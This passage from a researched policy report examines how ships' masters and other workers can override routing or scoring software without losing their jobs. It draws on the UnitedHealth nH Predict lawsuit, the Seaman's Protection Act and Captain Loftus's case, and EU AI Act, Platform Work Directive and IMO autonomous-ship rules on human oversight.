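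If the report is accurate, the goal left almost no room for judgement about an individual patient, since one per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. An employee might have had more freedom if managers averaged the results over many patients. Across 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days, the margin would be 10 days. Two patients who each needed an extra week would exceed that, unless the employee sent others home early.

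Patients and their families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict to deny coverage in breach of its insurance contracts. The company says the program is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. It has also argued that ordinary efforts to maximise profit are not evidence of bad faith.

The court has not decided who is right. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that a judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed two contract claims to continue. The company's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The patients can therefore try to prove that the company broke this promise.

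The company wanted to limit the first stage of the case to whether it had used nH Predict "in place of" physician medical directors when it refused care to the named patients. That question concerns formal authority, and a physician's signature on each refusal might largely answer it. The signatures would not show whether the physicians had felt free to disagree with the program. The court rejected the proposal.

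In March 2026, the court ordered the company to produce evidence more directly relevant to that freedom. The order covers documents, going back to November 2017, about the pay and performance reviews of the staff who recommend how much care patients should receive. It also covers documents on whether the company designed the program to replace physicians' decisions, and on the work of its internal AI Review Board. The company did not have to hand over the program's source code or every employee's disciplinary record. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the patients won at least part of what they requested in six of seven categories.

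The same order cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the patients' allegations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the software. The company began using naviHealth's services and nH Predict together, so stricter reviews by staff could have raised the denial rate even without the software's predictions. The figure also doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

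In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set new deadlines for evidence and for the patients' request to sue on behalf of a wider class. The company later asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits that would in effect change prices approved by a regulator. In August, the patients opposed this in their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) because the deadline had passed more than a year earlier.

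The claim that the AI in the UnitedHealth case had a 90% error rate is an allegation that the patients have yet to prove. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, responds to social media posts that stated the figure as fact and presented the case as breaking news. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, considers the case important but points out that it is almost three years old.

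### A 1% target on a ship

The reported naviHealth target resembles the adherence rates that some routing suppliers calculate, although there is little public evidence that shipping companies set such targets for individual masters. On the 12.5-day example voyage, a 1% limit on extra time would allow three hours, but the storm detour at 14 knots took 21 hours. A master who made the detour would miss the target despite having full legal authority to make it.

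Averaging over a year would help only up to a point. Twenty such voyages take 250 days, so a 1% allowance would be two and a half days. Two storm detours would fit within it, but a third would exceed it. The third storm might be the worst of the year, and the master would then have the strongest reason to stay on the direct route.

A looser target would do less harm. The operator described earlier, whose ships followed 84% of route suggestions, could set its target at that level, which would allow about one refusal in six. It could also exclude safety detours from the count, as long as it accepted the master's reason without a long argument.

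Masters have a strong motive to refuse a bad target that insurance employees lack, because they sail on the ship and may die if the route is too dangerous. They are therefore likely to resist more firmly, at least when they recognise the danger. But a patient who loses care too early knows about it and can appeal or sue. If a master takes an unsafe route to meet a target and the ship arrives undamaged, the company's records will show only that it arrived on time.

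## Protections that made refusal possible in practice

A master who misses a 1% target because of a third storm detour in a year needs to know whether the company can remove them from command. SOLAS V/34-1 doesn't settle this, because governments left out the job protection that IMO had proposed in 1979. Retaliation laws, criminal penalties, inspections, complaint channels and promises of support each provide some of the missing protection, but for most of them there is little public evidence of whether they work. The fullest record concerns an American law and a captain who used it.

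### The Seaman's Protection Act

In 1983 a US appeals court ruled that the general workplace safety law did not protect a seaman who lost his job for calling the Coast Guard about a possible violation. Congress responded a year later by passing the Seaman's Protection Act. *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Employee Protection Provision* (2016), a set of rules from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, traces the Act's history and explains how seafarers can use it.

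The Act originally protected only reports to the Coast Guard. It now also covers reports to other federal agencies, help with accident investigations and accurate reports of working hours. Many seafarers in the World Maritime University survey admitted to adjusting their records, so the protection for accurate hours addresses a common problem.

Since 2002 the Act has protected some refusals to work as well, on three conditions:

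- The seafarer reasonably expects that a duty ordered by the employer would seriously injure someone on board or a member of the public.
- A reasonable person in the same position would see a real danger of injury or serious harm to health. This test appears in the text of the Act, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Seaman's Protection Act, 46 U.S.C. §2114 (SPA)*.
- The seafarer has asked the employer to correct the danger and has not succeeded.

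These conditions do not fit well when a master refuses a computed route. A route that a charterer's software sends as advice may not be an order from the employer. A master who turns away from a storm, as SOLAS V/34-1 allows, has not first asked the office to correct anything. The Act's test also depends on what a reasonable person would have concluded, while SOLAS relies on the master's professional judgement. A master can strengthen a claim to protection by telling the office why the route is dangerous and asking for another, which also creates the kind of dated record that arbitrators look for.

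The rules of proof favour the seafarer. A seafarer who complains to OSHA within 180 days has to show that the report or refusal was probably a "contributing factor" in the punishment, meaning that it affected the decision in some way, even if other reasons did too. The employer then loses unless it proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. This standard falls between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt".

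A company might remove a master partly because the ship ran aground and partly because the master reported a fault to the Coast Guard. In that case, the master wins unless the company shows it is highly probable that it would have removed the master for the grounding alone.

### Captain Loftus and the *Horizon Trader*

In 2007, John Loftus took command of the *Horizon Trader*, an 813-foot container ship that sailed between New Jersey, Florida and Puerto Rico for Horizon Lines. Judge Calianos, who later heard his case, described the events in detail in *Decision and Order Awarding Damages* (2016).

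In October 2011 Loftus told Horizon's chief executive that he had reported serious safety problems to the Coast Guard and to the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a classification society that acts as the Coast Guard's agent. The problems included repeated fires in the ship's power boxes, and he said he had been asking the company for repairs for ten years. The Coast Guard inspected the ship in Jacksonville and San Juan and condemned a substantial amount of equipment. Horizon had to take the hazardous power boxes out of service and rent replacements.

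Some managers resented the reports. One vice president tried twice in 2012 to fire Loftus over them, but a colleague advised that this would be improper. In August 2012 Loftus sent managers a list of 13 problems. Two vice presidents flew to San Juan and came to his room unannounced, and one of them searched his refrigerator for alcohol. Loftus said he would contact the regulators himself if the company did not. Horizon called ABS, which gave the company 30 days to repair the equipment. Loftus complained to an ABS inspector again in February 2013, and a manager called to ask him whether he was the source.

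On 6 March 2013 the ship was heading for New Jersey, with a severe storm expected later that day. Loftus sent the chief mate and other crew members on deck to secure loose rubbish bins. He feared that losing the bins overboard would break marine pollution rules, which Horizon was already on probation for violating. While the mate waited for a rope to secure a large door, the door swung open and badly injured him.

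A helicopter took the mate off that afternoon. By the evening the wind had reached 100 knots and the ship was rolling to 50 degrees. The office demanded at least nine times that Loftus test crew members for drugs and alcohol. He carried out alcohol tests but refused to leave the bridge for the drug tests, writing that the safety of the ship came first. After 36 to 48 hours on the bridge without sleep, he brought the ship into port with no loss of life or cargo. Another ship sailing to New York had lost 80 containers.

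Loftus had refused repeated demands from shore during a storm, though these were about drug-testing rules rather than money. On 2 April he asked the Coast Guard how a master should choose between a testing deadline and the ship's safety. An inspector replied that the company was responsible for deciding how to meet the testing rules, and that the Coast Guard could act only if the company broke them.

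Loftus also wrote to Andrew Phillips, Horizon's designated person ashore. Nine days later, Phillips and the chief compliance officer boarded the ship unexpectedly. Phillips accepted that only Loftus could have decided whether to ignore the demands, but told him to contact the company before going to regulators. The compliance officer later testified that after this meeting he knew Horizon needed to dismiss or demote Loftus. The company had not finished investigating the accident at that point.

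On 28 May Horizon removed Loftus from command, citing poor judgement in sending people on deck in heavy weather, and offered him work as a chief mate. He declined and left the company. Horizon did not let him back on board, so crew members packed six years of his belongings and brought them to him on the dock.

| Date | Step | Time since removal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2013 | Loftus complains to OSHA | 3 weeks |
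| 6 August 2014 | OSHA dismisses the complaint because Horizon had won an arbitration over the same allegations | 14 months |
| May 2015 | Judge hears nine witnesses | 23 months |
| 12 July 2016 | Judge rules for Loftus | 3 years, 1 month |
| 24 May 2018 | Review board upholds the award | Almost 5 years |

Calianos rejected Horizon's explanation. Four maritime experts agreed that the weather was not bad when the door hit the mate, and the ship's log recorded moderate conditions. The terrible weather came hours later. The managers who chose the penalty had not checked official weather data or consulted a weather expert. Horizon had suspended, not demoted, another captain who broke its alcohol policy, and demoting a master to chief mate was unprecedented.

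The judge awarded $655,198.90 in back pay with interest, $10,000 for distress and $225,000 in punitive damages, plus legal costs. Horizon had argued that Loftus was entitled to at most $61,406. After the review board upheld the award, gCaptain (2018) reported a judgment of $1.1 million.

Horizon also argued that Loftus had only asked the regulators questions. In an earlier case, a skipper had telephoned the Coast Guard to check whether a limit on working hours still applied, without naming his employer. A court held that the call was an inquiry, not a report, so the Act did not protect him. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions* (2018) explains that Loftus's case was different because he had described violations and urged the authorities to act. Masters may not know this distinction, and a cautious one might well begin with a question.

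### What the award could not repair

Loftus won his case, but too late to get his command back. Horizon had ended its operations on the route in January 2015, so he had no ship to return to when Judge Calianos ruled. Calianos refused to award pay for later years, partly for that reason and partly because Loftus's Parkinson's disease made the length of his remaining career too uncertain. Loftus may have had a faster option, since the Act lets a seafarer move a case to federal court if the Department of Labor has not issued a final decision within 210 days, though federal trials can also take years.

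Other masters can't count on winning. OSHA found merit in 533 of 29,382 determinations, or 1.8%, across all the retaliation laws it enforced from 2007 to 2017. Including settlements, 25% of outcomes were positive for the person who complained. Suppose a master stands to lose $555,000 in pay, as Loftus did before counting his severance payment, and has a 25% chance of recovering all of it. The master's expected loss is about $416,000. A master with strong evidence would have better odds, since many of the complaints were probably weak, but a settlement may pay less than the full loss.

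Few seafarers use the Act. OSHA completed between 9 and 12 cases a year under it from 2018 to 2023. The U.S. Department of Labor lists 31 cases that reached its judges under docket years 2012 to 2025. Ten ended in settlements, and three led to orders awarding damages or benefits. These low numbers could mean that American shipping companies rarely punish people for reporting, or that few seafarers know about the Act or dare to use it.

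Most of the successful cases concern reports. In *Gaffney* (2006), a court upheld punitive damages of $25,000 each for officers of a gambling ship who lost their jobs after challenging a relaxation of its licensing requirements. In *Polek* (2012), an engineer who had reported a crack in the hull received $100,000 in punitive damages. ISHN's *Seaman fired for cooperating with investigation into his brother's death* (2019) describes an OSHA finding against the barge company Bouchard Transportation. What appears to be the same case was settled in 2021.

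In another case, a tug captain's mate hit a barge while the captain was asleep off watch. According to Midpage's *Harley Marine Services, Inc. v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2017), the company blamed the captain for the crew's failure to report the accident, but a judge found that the company had broken the Act and ordered it to reinstate him. The accident happened in October 2010, and the company's appeal was still before a federal court in 2016.

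None of these people lost a job for refusing a route. Loftus refused an instruction from shore, and Calianos praised his "exceptional judgment" in putting the ship first, but the award was based on his reports to regulators. The arbitrators who sided with cautious masters in charter disputes protected the owner's money, not the master's job. There is therefore good evidence that American law protects a master who reports a danger, but its protection for a master who refuses a computed route is largely untested.

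The Act also covers only a small part of world shipping, because it applies only to people who work on ships that are American-flagged or owned by American citizens or companies. Bloomberg Law's *Ship Photographer Who Reported Safety Violations Isn't 'Seaman'* (2022) reports on a Carnival photographer who said the company had fired him for complaining about safety. He lost because Carnival, despite having offices in Florida, was incorporated in Panama. OSHA has since widened its definition of an American company to include one whose main place of business is in the United States, but the change came after Carnival dismissed him in 2014.

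Loftus told gCaptain that the *El Faro* disaster might not have happened if its crew had felt safe to report deficiencies to the Coast Guard. Reports might have led to repairs, such as fixing the wind gauge, but probably would not have changed the master's course, because he did not believe he was sailing into the hurricane.

### Criminal penalties and inspections

Retaliation law compensates a master after the harm, while a criminal penalty is meant to deter the interference. Under the UK government's 2020 regulations, anyone who prevents or restricts a master's safety decision can go to prison for up to two years, the same maximum a master faces for planning a voyage badly. The UK government set the same penalty for interference in 1997, but exempted anyone with a reasonable excuse.

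A maximum sentence is weak evidence of protection unless prosecutors use it. The UK Government's *Annex D Offences and Penalties Comparison Table between 2020 and 2026 Regs* lists the possible offenders and the penalty for each offence, but gives no prosecution figures. The plan to name the owner, charterer and Company as possible offenders would make it clearer whom to charge, but would not make the interference easier to prove.

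That would be difficult in many of the situations seafarers describe. With the "You decide" messages to captains of the Chinese tankers, for example, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the words restricted the master. The master would be the main witness and might still depend on the company for work, and the manager might live in another country.

The British authorities can also detain a ship that breaks the rule on the master's discretion. This power covers foreign ships in British waters, so it is useful when the person responsible is out of reach. It is an example of port state control, under which a country inspects foreign ships in its ports and can detain those that break international rules.

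Detention can cost a company money immediately. At $15,000 a day in hire, two days in port would cost about as much as the 21-hour storm detour in the earlier example. But who pays depends on the charter, so the owner could lose money because of pressure from the charterer. A master who complained to an inspector might also expect the company to blame the complaint for the delay.

Inspections work best on things an inspector can see. On the *Horizon Trader*, inspectors condemned equipment that Loftus had been asking the company to replace for years, and Horizon had to act. These were American inspections of an American ship rather than port state control, but they are good evidence that an outside authority can succeed where a master's requests have failed. But the same Coast Guard could not help when Loftus described nine demands for tests during a storm, because the demands did not break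 a specific rule.

An inspector looking for commercial pressure would face a similar difficulty, and would need emails, telephone records or a frank conversation with the master to find out how the office treats a refusal. Routing software could help if the company keeps a record of every override and the messages that followed. An inspector could then read what the office wrote to masters after their last ten detours.

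### The designated person, unions and insurers

Under the ISM Code, the designated person ashore must have direct access to the highest level of management, monitor safety on each ship, and make sure it has enough support from land. Complaining to this person could be faster than going to court, since a designated person who agrees with the master can ask the chief executive to stop the pressure that day.

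The *Horizon Trader* case is evidence against relying on the designated person to protect a master. Loftus wrote to Phillips, the designated person, about the drug tests and lost his command eight weeks later. Phillips was also the company's environmental compliance manager, and his advice about going to regulators served the company's reputation. Another Horizon manager who served as designated person confirmed that Loftus's reports "did not always bode well shore side". A designated person is an employee and may find it hard to side with a master against senior colleagues.

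One response is to hold the designated person legally responsible. The South African Government's *Merchant Shipping (Safety Management) Regulations, 2003* (2003) make it an offence, punishable by up to 12 months in prison, for a company, a master or a designated person to neglect certain safety duties. A personal penalty gives the designated person a reason to act on a complaint and an argument to use with a chief executive who would rather ignore it. It might also encourage the designated person to keep orderly records instead of solving the problem.

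Union agreements can make particular refusals much easier. Under agreements that seafarers' unions and employers negotiate in the International Bargaining Forum, crews can refuse to sail into designated warlike areas and go home at the company's expense. Nobody has to argue whether the danger is real, because the negotiators have already listed the areas. Storms are harder to handle this way, but an agreement could list conditions in which the company accepts a detour without review, such as forecast waves above a height set for that ship.

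A union agreement is less helpful if the parties disagree about why a master lost the job. It usually sends the dispute to arbitration, which can be quicker than a court. But Loftus lost his arbitration, and OSHA relied on the result when it dismissed his complaint. He won only because the judge heard the evidence again. Under the American rules, an employment agreement can't waive a seafarer's rights under the Act, so a master can be protected by both the agreement and the Act. In countries without such a law, the arbitrator's decision might be final.

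The Maritime Labour Convention, an international treaty on seafarers' working conditions, such as pay and hours of rest, also requires governments to prohibit victimisation of seafarers who complain. A master could rely on it when reporting that the crew was too tired to sail, but not when objecting to a route only because of the weather.

Insurers have so far offered advice. In the leaflet, the International Group of P&I Clubs acknowledges that some masters hesitate to use their authority for fear of repercussions, and recommends that company leaders and shore managers assure masters in advance that they will have support, "without the threat of consequence". The clubs have a financial interest in cautious masters because they cover many of the claims made when a ship injures people or pollutes the sea.

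The leaflet offers no evidence that such assurances work, and it limits them to "legitimate circumstances" without explaining who decides what is legitimate. Horizon had made a similar promise in March 2011, when its chief executive told staff to bring any doubt about a ship's legal compliance to senior managers at once, or to call an ethics hotline. The company also had an internal policy encouraging safety reports. It still removed Loftus two years later.

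An assurance would be more convincing if it committed the company to something specific, such as keeping a master on full pay and in command until someone outside the office had reviewed a disputed detour. Insurers could encourage this by asking companies at renewal which masters made detours in the past year and whether they still command their ships. The leaflet contains no such requirement.

### The coercion rule for truck drivers

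American truck drivers, like ship's masters, come under pressure from customers who do not employ them. Since January 2016 a federal regulation, 49 CFR 390.6, has forbidden trucking companies, shippers, cargo receivers and freight brokers to coerce a driver into breaking safety rules. Coercion includes threatening to withhold work, or withholding it to punish a driver who refused. The driver must first object and say, at least in general terms, which rule the trip would break. The driver can then complain within 90 days of the coercion to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which can fine the offender.

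This rule can cover bad weather, because another federal regulation requires drivers to stop when ice, snow or fog makes driving too dangerous. A cargo receiver could therefore be guilty of coercion for threatening to give a driver no more work unless the driver continued through an ice storm. Under SOLAS V/34-1, however, a charterer who threatened not to accept a master on its ships again could argue that the master had remained free to decide.

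The trucking rule is therefore clearer than the maritime one about threats, and it covers customers as well as the employer. But it requires a breach of a specific safety rule, and SOLAS V/34-1 does not. A rule for ships could combine the two by forbidding anyone to threaten a master with loss of work over a safety decision.

The coercion rule does not compensate drivers. To recover lost wages, drivers use a separate retaliation law, the Surface Transportation Assistance Act, which also supplied the procedures for seafarers' complaints. From 2018 to 2023, OSHA completed 1,886 cases under the truck drivers' law and 61 under the seafarers' law. The difference is not evidence that truck drivers are better protected, because there are far more of them. These cases also concern retaliation, while a different agency handles coercion, so they don't show how often anyone has paid a fine for coercing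 a driver. The coercion rule is therefore a useful drafting model, but its effect is unproven.

### Protection and poor judgement

Companies can reasonably object that strong protection might keep a bad master in command. Under the contributing-factor test, a careless master who regularly sends reports to the Coast Guard could become difficult to remove, because the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed the master for carelessness alone. If its evidence is fairly good but falls short of that standard, the company will lose even when it was right about the master.

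Horizon argued that Loftus knew he had shown poor judgement when the mate was injured, and had contacted the regulators to protect himself. But he had been reporting problems for well over a year before the accident, which counted against this claim. A master who first reported problems the day after a serious mistake would have a weaker case.

In the same month as the *Horizon Trader* appeal, the U.S. Department of Labor's review board ruled against a truck driver under the same rules of proof that had helped Loftus. A car had become trapped under his truck in an accident, and the car's driver sued his employer. The truck driver then wrote in an email that the company's failure to repair the signal lights had contributed to the accident. He had not mentioned faulty lights in his earlier accounts to the police and the truck's owner. The company fired him for inconsistency, and he claimed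 retaliation. He lost because the board upheld a judge's finding that he was not credible.

A crew member's refusal to obey the master is a harder problem. The American Act protects mates, engineers and other crew as well as masters. While OSHA was drafting its rules, the Chamber of Shipping of America asked it to exempt emergencies from the right to refuse work, but OSHA declined. The Chamber's concern was understandable, because a refusal to close a hatch or fight a fire could endanger everyone on board. But an emergency is also when an order is most likely to get someone killed, and the existing test already depends on whether a reasonable person would have seen a real danger.

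A rule can protect a master's refusals without protecting everything else the master does. Protecting detours and safety reports mainly helps overcautious masters, whose mistakes cost the parties money, rather than masters who endanger the crew by sailing into storms too readily. If an overcautious master made five needless detours a year at $29,500 each, the annual cost would be $147,500. A $20 million accident would cost as much as about 135 years of such detours.

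A refusal can occasionally be the dangerous choice. The master of the *Eemslift Hendrika* stayed at sea against advice to shelter, and protecting his job would not have made that decision safer. A disciplinary court, like the one that suspended his licence, judges such a case more fairly than an employer that may have its own reasons for wanting to dismiss him.

An employer that doubts a master's competence can also collect proper evidence before acting. Horizon could have checked the weather records for the morning of the accident, asked someone without a stake in the dispute to investigate, and kept Loftus on full pay in the meantime. Instead, it put John Hazel, the manager who had demanded the drug tests, on the investigation team.

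## What rules on AI oversight protect and what they leave out

The protections described so far deal with pressure from people, such as a manager who demotes a master or a customer who threatens to withhold work. The European Union's AI Act and Platform Work Directive, and the code for autonomous ships that IMO adopted in May 2026, are newer rules about people who oversee software. None of them yet protects the job of a master who refuses a computed route, although one sentence in the directive could if it covered ships.

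### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act places its main design requirements on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
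- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

A rule like this could have helped the officers of the *El Faro*, who didn't know how old their storm data were. It would have done less for the master who was ordered to berth at night with one tug, because he understood the danger and the company overruled him.

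Stopping software is also more complicated on a ship than in an office. If the master switches off a program that controls engine speed, the ship keeps moving. The supplier has to decide whether the engine then holds its last speed or slows down, and either could be dangerous in some sea conditions.

Another article of the Act requires the company using a high-risk system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But Article 14 does not prohibit the company from counting how often they override the system, or from replacing those who override it most. The Act also extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it. Like the American Seaman's Protection Act, it therefore gives more protection to someone who reports a problem than to someone who refuses a recommendation.

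### Whether routing software is high-risk

A program that searches for the cheapest route could count as AI under the EU AI Act even if it learns nothing from data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists systems based on "search and optimisation" among AI technologies. Counting as AI would not by itself make the program high-risk.

An AI system can be high-risk by being a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates and that an outside body must assess. Under the July amendments, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation" is not a safety component. But a system is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

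A supplier of routing software could argue that its product only saves fuel, but this argument is weaker if the supplier also advertises the product as a way to avoid dangerous weather, as ZeroNorth does. The supplier could still reply that the master checks every route, so a bad route endangers nobody by itself. The word "malfunction" is also a difficulty, because a program that correctly applies a wave limit set too high for the ship has not malfunctioned, even if its route is dangerous.

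Even a safety component on a ship's bridge would not come directly under Article 14. The EU's Marine Equipment Directive is listed in Section B of the Act's first annex, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Most of the Act does not apply to products in that section. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes technical standards for marine equipment, according to the European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026), a proposal to IMO. Those standards cover equipment such as radar and electronic charts. They would probably not cover a separate service ashore that computes a route and emails it to the ship.

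Annex III of the Act also lists high-risk uses of AI, such as safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page mentions digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not shipping. Software that only advises a master on routes therefore seems to fall outside the high-risk rules in most cases.

### A system that scores masters

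Software that evaluates the master's performance is much more likely to be classed as high-risk. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, Annex III covers AI intended to make decisions about promotion or termination, allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour, or monitor and evaluate performance. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples from other industries, several of which have close equivalents at sea.

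| Commission's example | Classification | Possible equivalent in shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler that lowers the priority of workers who decline certain shifts | High-risk | System that offers fewer contracts to masters who override routes |
| Tool that alerts an employee when a parcel leaves its expected route | Outside the category | Alert that a ship has left its advised route |
| App that suggests delivery areas, with no penalty and no record of who followed the advice | Outside the category | Route advice that nobody tracks |
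| Program that compiles attendance records without scoring or flagging anyone | In the category but exempt | Monthly list of voyages without scores or warnings |

A company could rely on the parcel example if it used adherence scores only to find faults in the software or the ship. That argument would fail if the office matched the scores with its crew list and used them to choose masters for the next contract. The exemption for simple record-keeping would not apply either. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains that systems that do profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's work, don't qualify for it.

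The classification depends on the system's intended use, so a ship-tracking tool is not high-risk just because somebody could misuse it. But a company that turns such a tool into a system for ranking masters can take on the supplier's legal duties. The original supplier must then provide technical information and other help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may convert the tool to a high-risk use. A routing supplier that opposes the ranking of masters therefore has a legal reason to prohibit it in its terms.

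Even if a scoring system is high-risk, its overseer under Article 14 would usually be a manager ashore, not the master. That manager must be able to understand the score's limitations and disregard the score. A manager who learns that the score counts storm detours as failures may judge a master more fairly. But a manager who prefers obedient masters can follow the score, and Article 14 gives the master no right to object.

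As of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply to the uses in Annex III, including worker management, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market will largely be exempt from the new requirements. If a supplier sells the first copy of a scoring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030, but few merchant masters work for a public authority.

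### Job protection in the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) covers companies that organise people's work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing platforms. Their software may assign jobs, set pay and suspend workers' accounts. Article 10 requires each platform to have enough staff to oversee these decisions. The staff must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including to override the software.

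The article then gives those staff "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they carry out this role. SOLAS has no such job protection, but the directive shows that lawmakers can put a power to override and protection from punishment in the same paragraph.

The guarantee does not specify whether it protects an overseer who overrides the software for a poor reason. The employer of the *Hill Harmony*'s master, for example, could reasonably have wanted to discuss his choice of route with him. A rule for ships would need to distinguish such a discussion from punishment.

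An office employee who oversees the software could also find it hard to prove why they were dismissed. If a platform worker shows facts suggesting that the platform dismissed them for using their rights under the directive, the platform has to prove that it had another reason. This rule covers people who perform platform work, such as couriers. The office employee may not qualify, and national law would then decide who has to prove what.

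Couriers and drivers have other protections that would be valuable to a master:

- The platform must explain the main factors in its automated decisions and how much weight each one has.
- A human being must take any decision to end a worker's contract or suspend an account.
- A worker can ask for a review of an automated decision and must receive a written reply within two weeks.
- The platform may not use automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on employed platform workers.

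The last rule covers a kind of pressure that SOLAS V/34-1 probably doesn't. An app that repeatedly warns a courier about slow deliveries during an ice storm could break the rule without giving an order. Under a similar rule for ships, a daily table of the extra fuel used on each detour might count as undue pressure.

Masters will rarely benefit from the directive itself. It covers digital labour platforms, which must organise individuals' work as an essential part of their service, and it excludes services whose main purpose is to exploit or share assets. A shipping company that carries cargo with its own crew is unlikely to qualify. An online crewing agency that assigned masters to ships might qualify, but the directive applies only to work performed in the EU, and a cargo ship spends much of its time elsewhere.

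EU countries had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Until a country has done so, a worker generally can't rely on the directive alone in a lawsuit against a private company. Governments often miss such deadlines, so two overseers doing the same job in different countries may have different protection. Courts have also had little time to decide what "other adverse treatment" means, such as whether it includes giving a smaller bonus to an employee who overrides the AI too often.

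### The master of an autonomous ship

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026 and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. The code is voluntary for now, but gCaptain reports that the IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would take effect through amendments to SOLAS in January 2032.

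The Code applies to cargo ships and the remote operations centres that control them from land. Under the Code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*. If anyone is on board, the master must be there too, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *IMO adopts autonomous ships code*. During drafting, an IMO working group agreed that the master should have the means to intervene when necessary, whatever the level of automation.

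The master's responsibility for the ship does not determine who pays or is blamed when something goes wrong. UiT's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* separates the master's operational responsibility from the accountability of those who design and run the software, and from legal liability, which the Code leaves unresolved. A master ashore might have only a few minutes to take over from a program that has led the ship into danger. The Air France pilots in Elish's account of the moral crumple zone were in a similar position.

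A master who works ashore also loses a strong reason to refuse a dangerous route, because the master's own life is no longer at risk if the ship sinks. The master still faces the charterer's deadline and the employer's opinion, and the manager who set the arrival time may work in the same building. The people who extended the uncrewed survey vessel's mission in CHIRP's report were not at risk either.

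SOLAS V/34-1 should still protect such a master, since the Code supplements existing IMO rules and doesn't replace them. But a country could weaken that protection by using an exemption power like the one in the British draft regulations.

The Code probably does not cover routing advice on an ordinary crewed ship. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* describes a late draft that defines an autonomous ship as one with equipment or systems that can operate without human assistance. Such a ship can have a crew and still fall under the Code. But routing software does not meet the definition if the master reads each proposed route and decides whether to load it. Software that adjusts the engine by itself comes closer to meeting it. UiT adds that the Code applies where a flag state considers the existing rules impracticable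 or insufficient for the autonomous function, so countries could treat the same speed controller differently.

All 27 EU countries and the Commission argue in a proposal to IMO that SOLAS, the ISM Code and the framework for autonomous ships all lack an adequate way to assess human oversight of AI in navigation equipment. They want IMO to develop standards in 2027 and 2028 so that crews can understand such systems and intervene effectively.

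Those standards would not address most commercial pressure. The European Commission's proposal covers only AI with a safety function and describes many optimisation tools as posing "little to no risk". The standards would apply when an authority approves the equipment, and would not govern what the office does after a master overrides it. An electronic chart that passed every test could still send the office a list of the master's detours, and the office could then complain about them.

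### Objectives, records and enforcement

The three instruments differ most in how they treat the person who overrides the software.

| | AI Act, Article 14 | Platform Work Directive | MASS Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective | Supplier and the company using the system | Platform, which must disclose the main factors and their weight | Company operating the ship, subject to flag state rules |
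| Using override records against the overseer | Not prohibited | Prohibited if it amounts to adverse treatment | Left to other laws |
| Protection from retaliation | None for an override | Yes | Left to other laws |
| Who enforces it | National market surveillance authorities | Labour and data protection authorities, and courts | Flag states that choose to apply it |
| Status in December 2026 | High-risk rules not yet in application | Deadline for national laws has just passed | Voluntary |

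None of the powers in Article 14 lets the overseer choose what the software tries to achieve. A master who had them all could override a route based on a 5-metre wave limit, but would have to do so again on the next voyage if the office kept that limit. Lowering the limit to 4 metres once could prevent many arguments.

The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to giving workers a say. A platform has to consult workers' representatives, who can bring in an expert, before it introduces or substantially changes its automated systems. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it pays the expert's reasonable costs. A seafarers' union with the same right could ask a naval architect to check the wave limits for a fleet before any master had to refuse a route.

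Under the directive, data protection authorities can fine a platform up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules on automated management, including Article 10. But they handle only data protection matters. An overseer who lost a job for overriding the software would more likely have to go to a labour court, and as Captain Loftus found, winning such a case can take years.

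Under the AI Act, authorities mainly check whether the supplier and the company using the system have met their duties. They could require a clearer warning on a screen, but Article 14 gives them no power to reinstate a master. The doctoral researcher Zahra Yusifli argues that the Act's focus on product safety fails to address the unequal power between employers and workers, and recommends separate rules for particular sectors. Shipping supports her argument, because a master will find it much harder to override the system if their next contract depends on not doing so.

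### Can oversight rules make bad software look safe?

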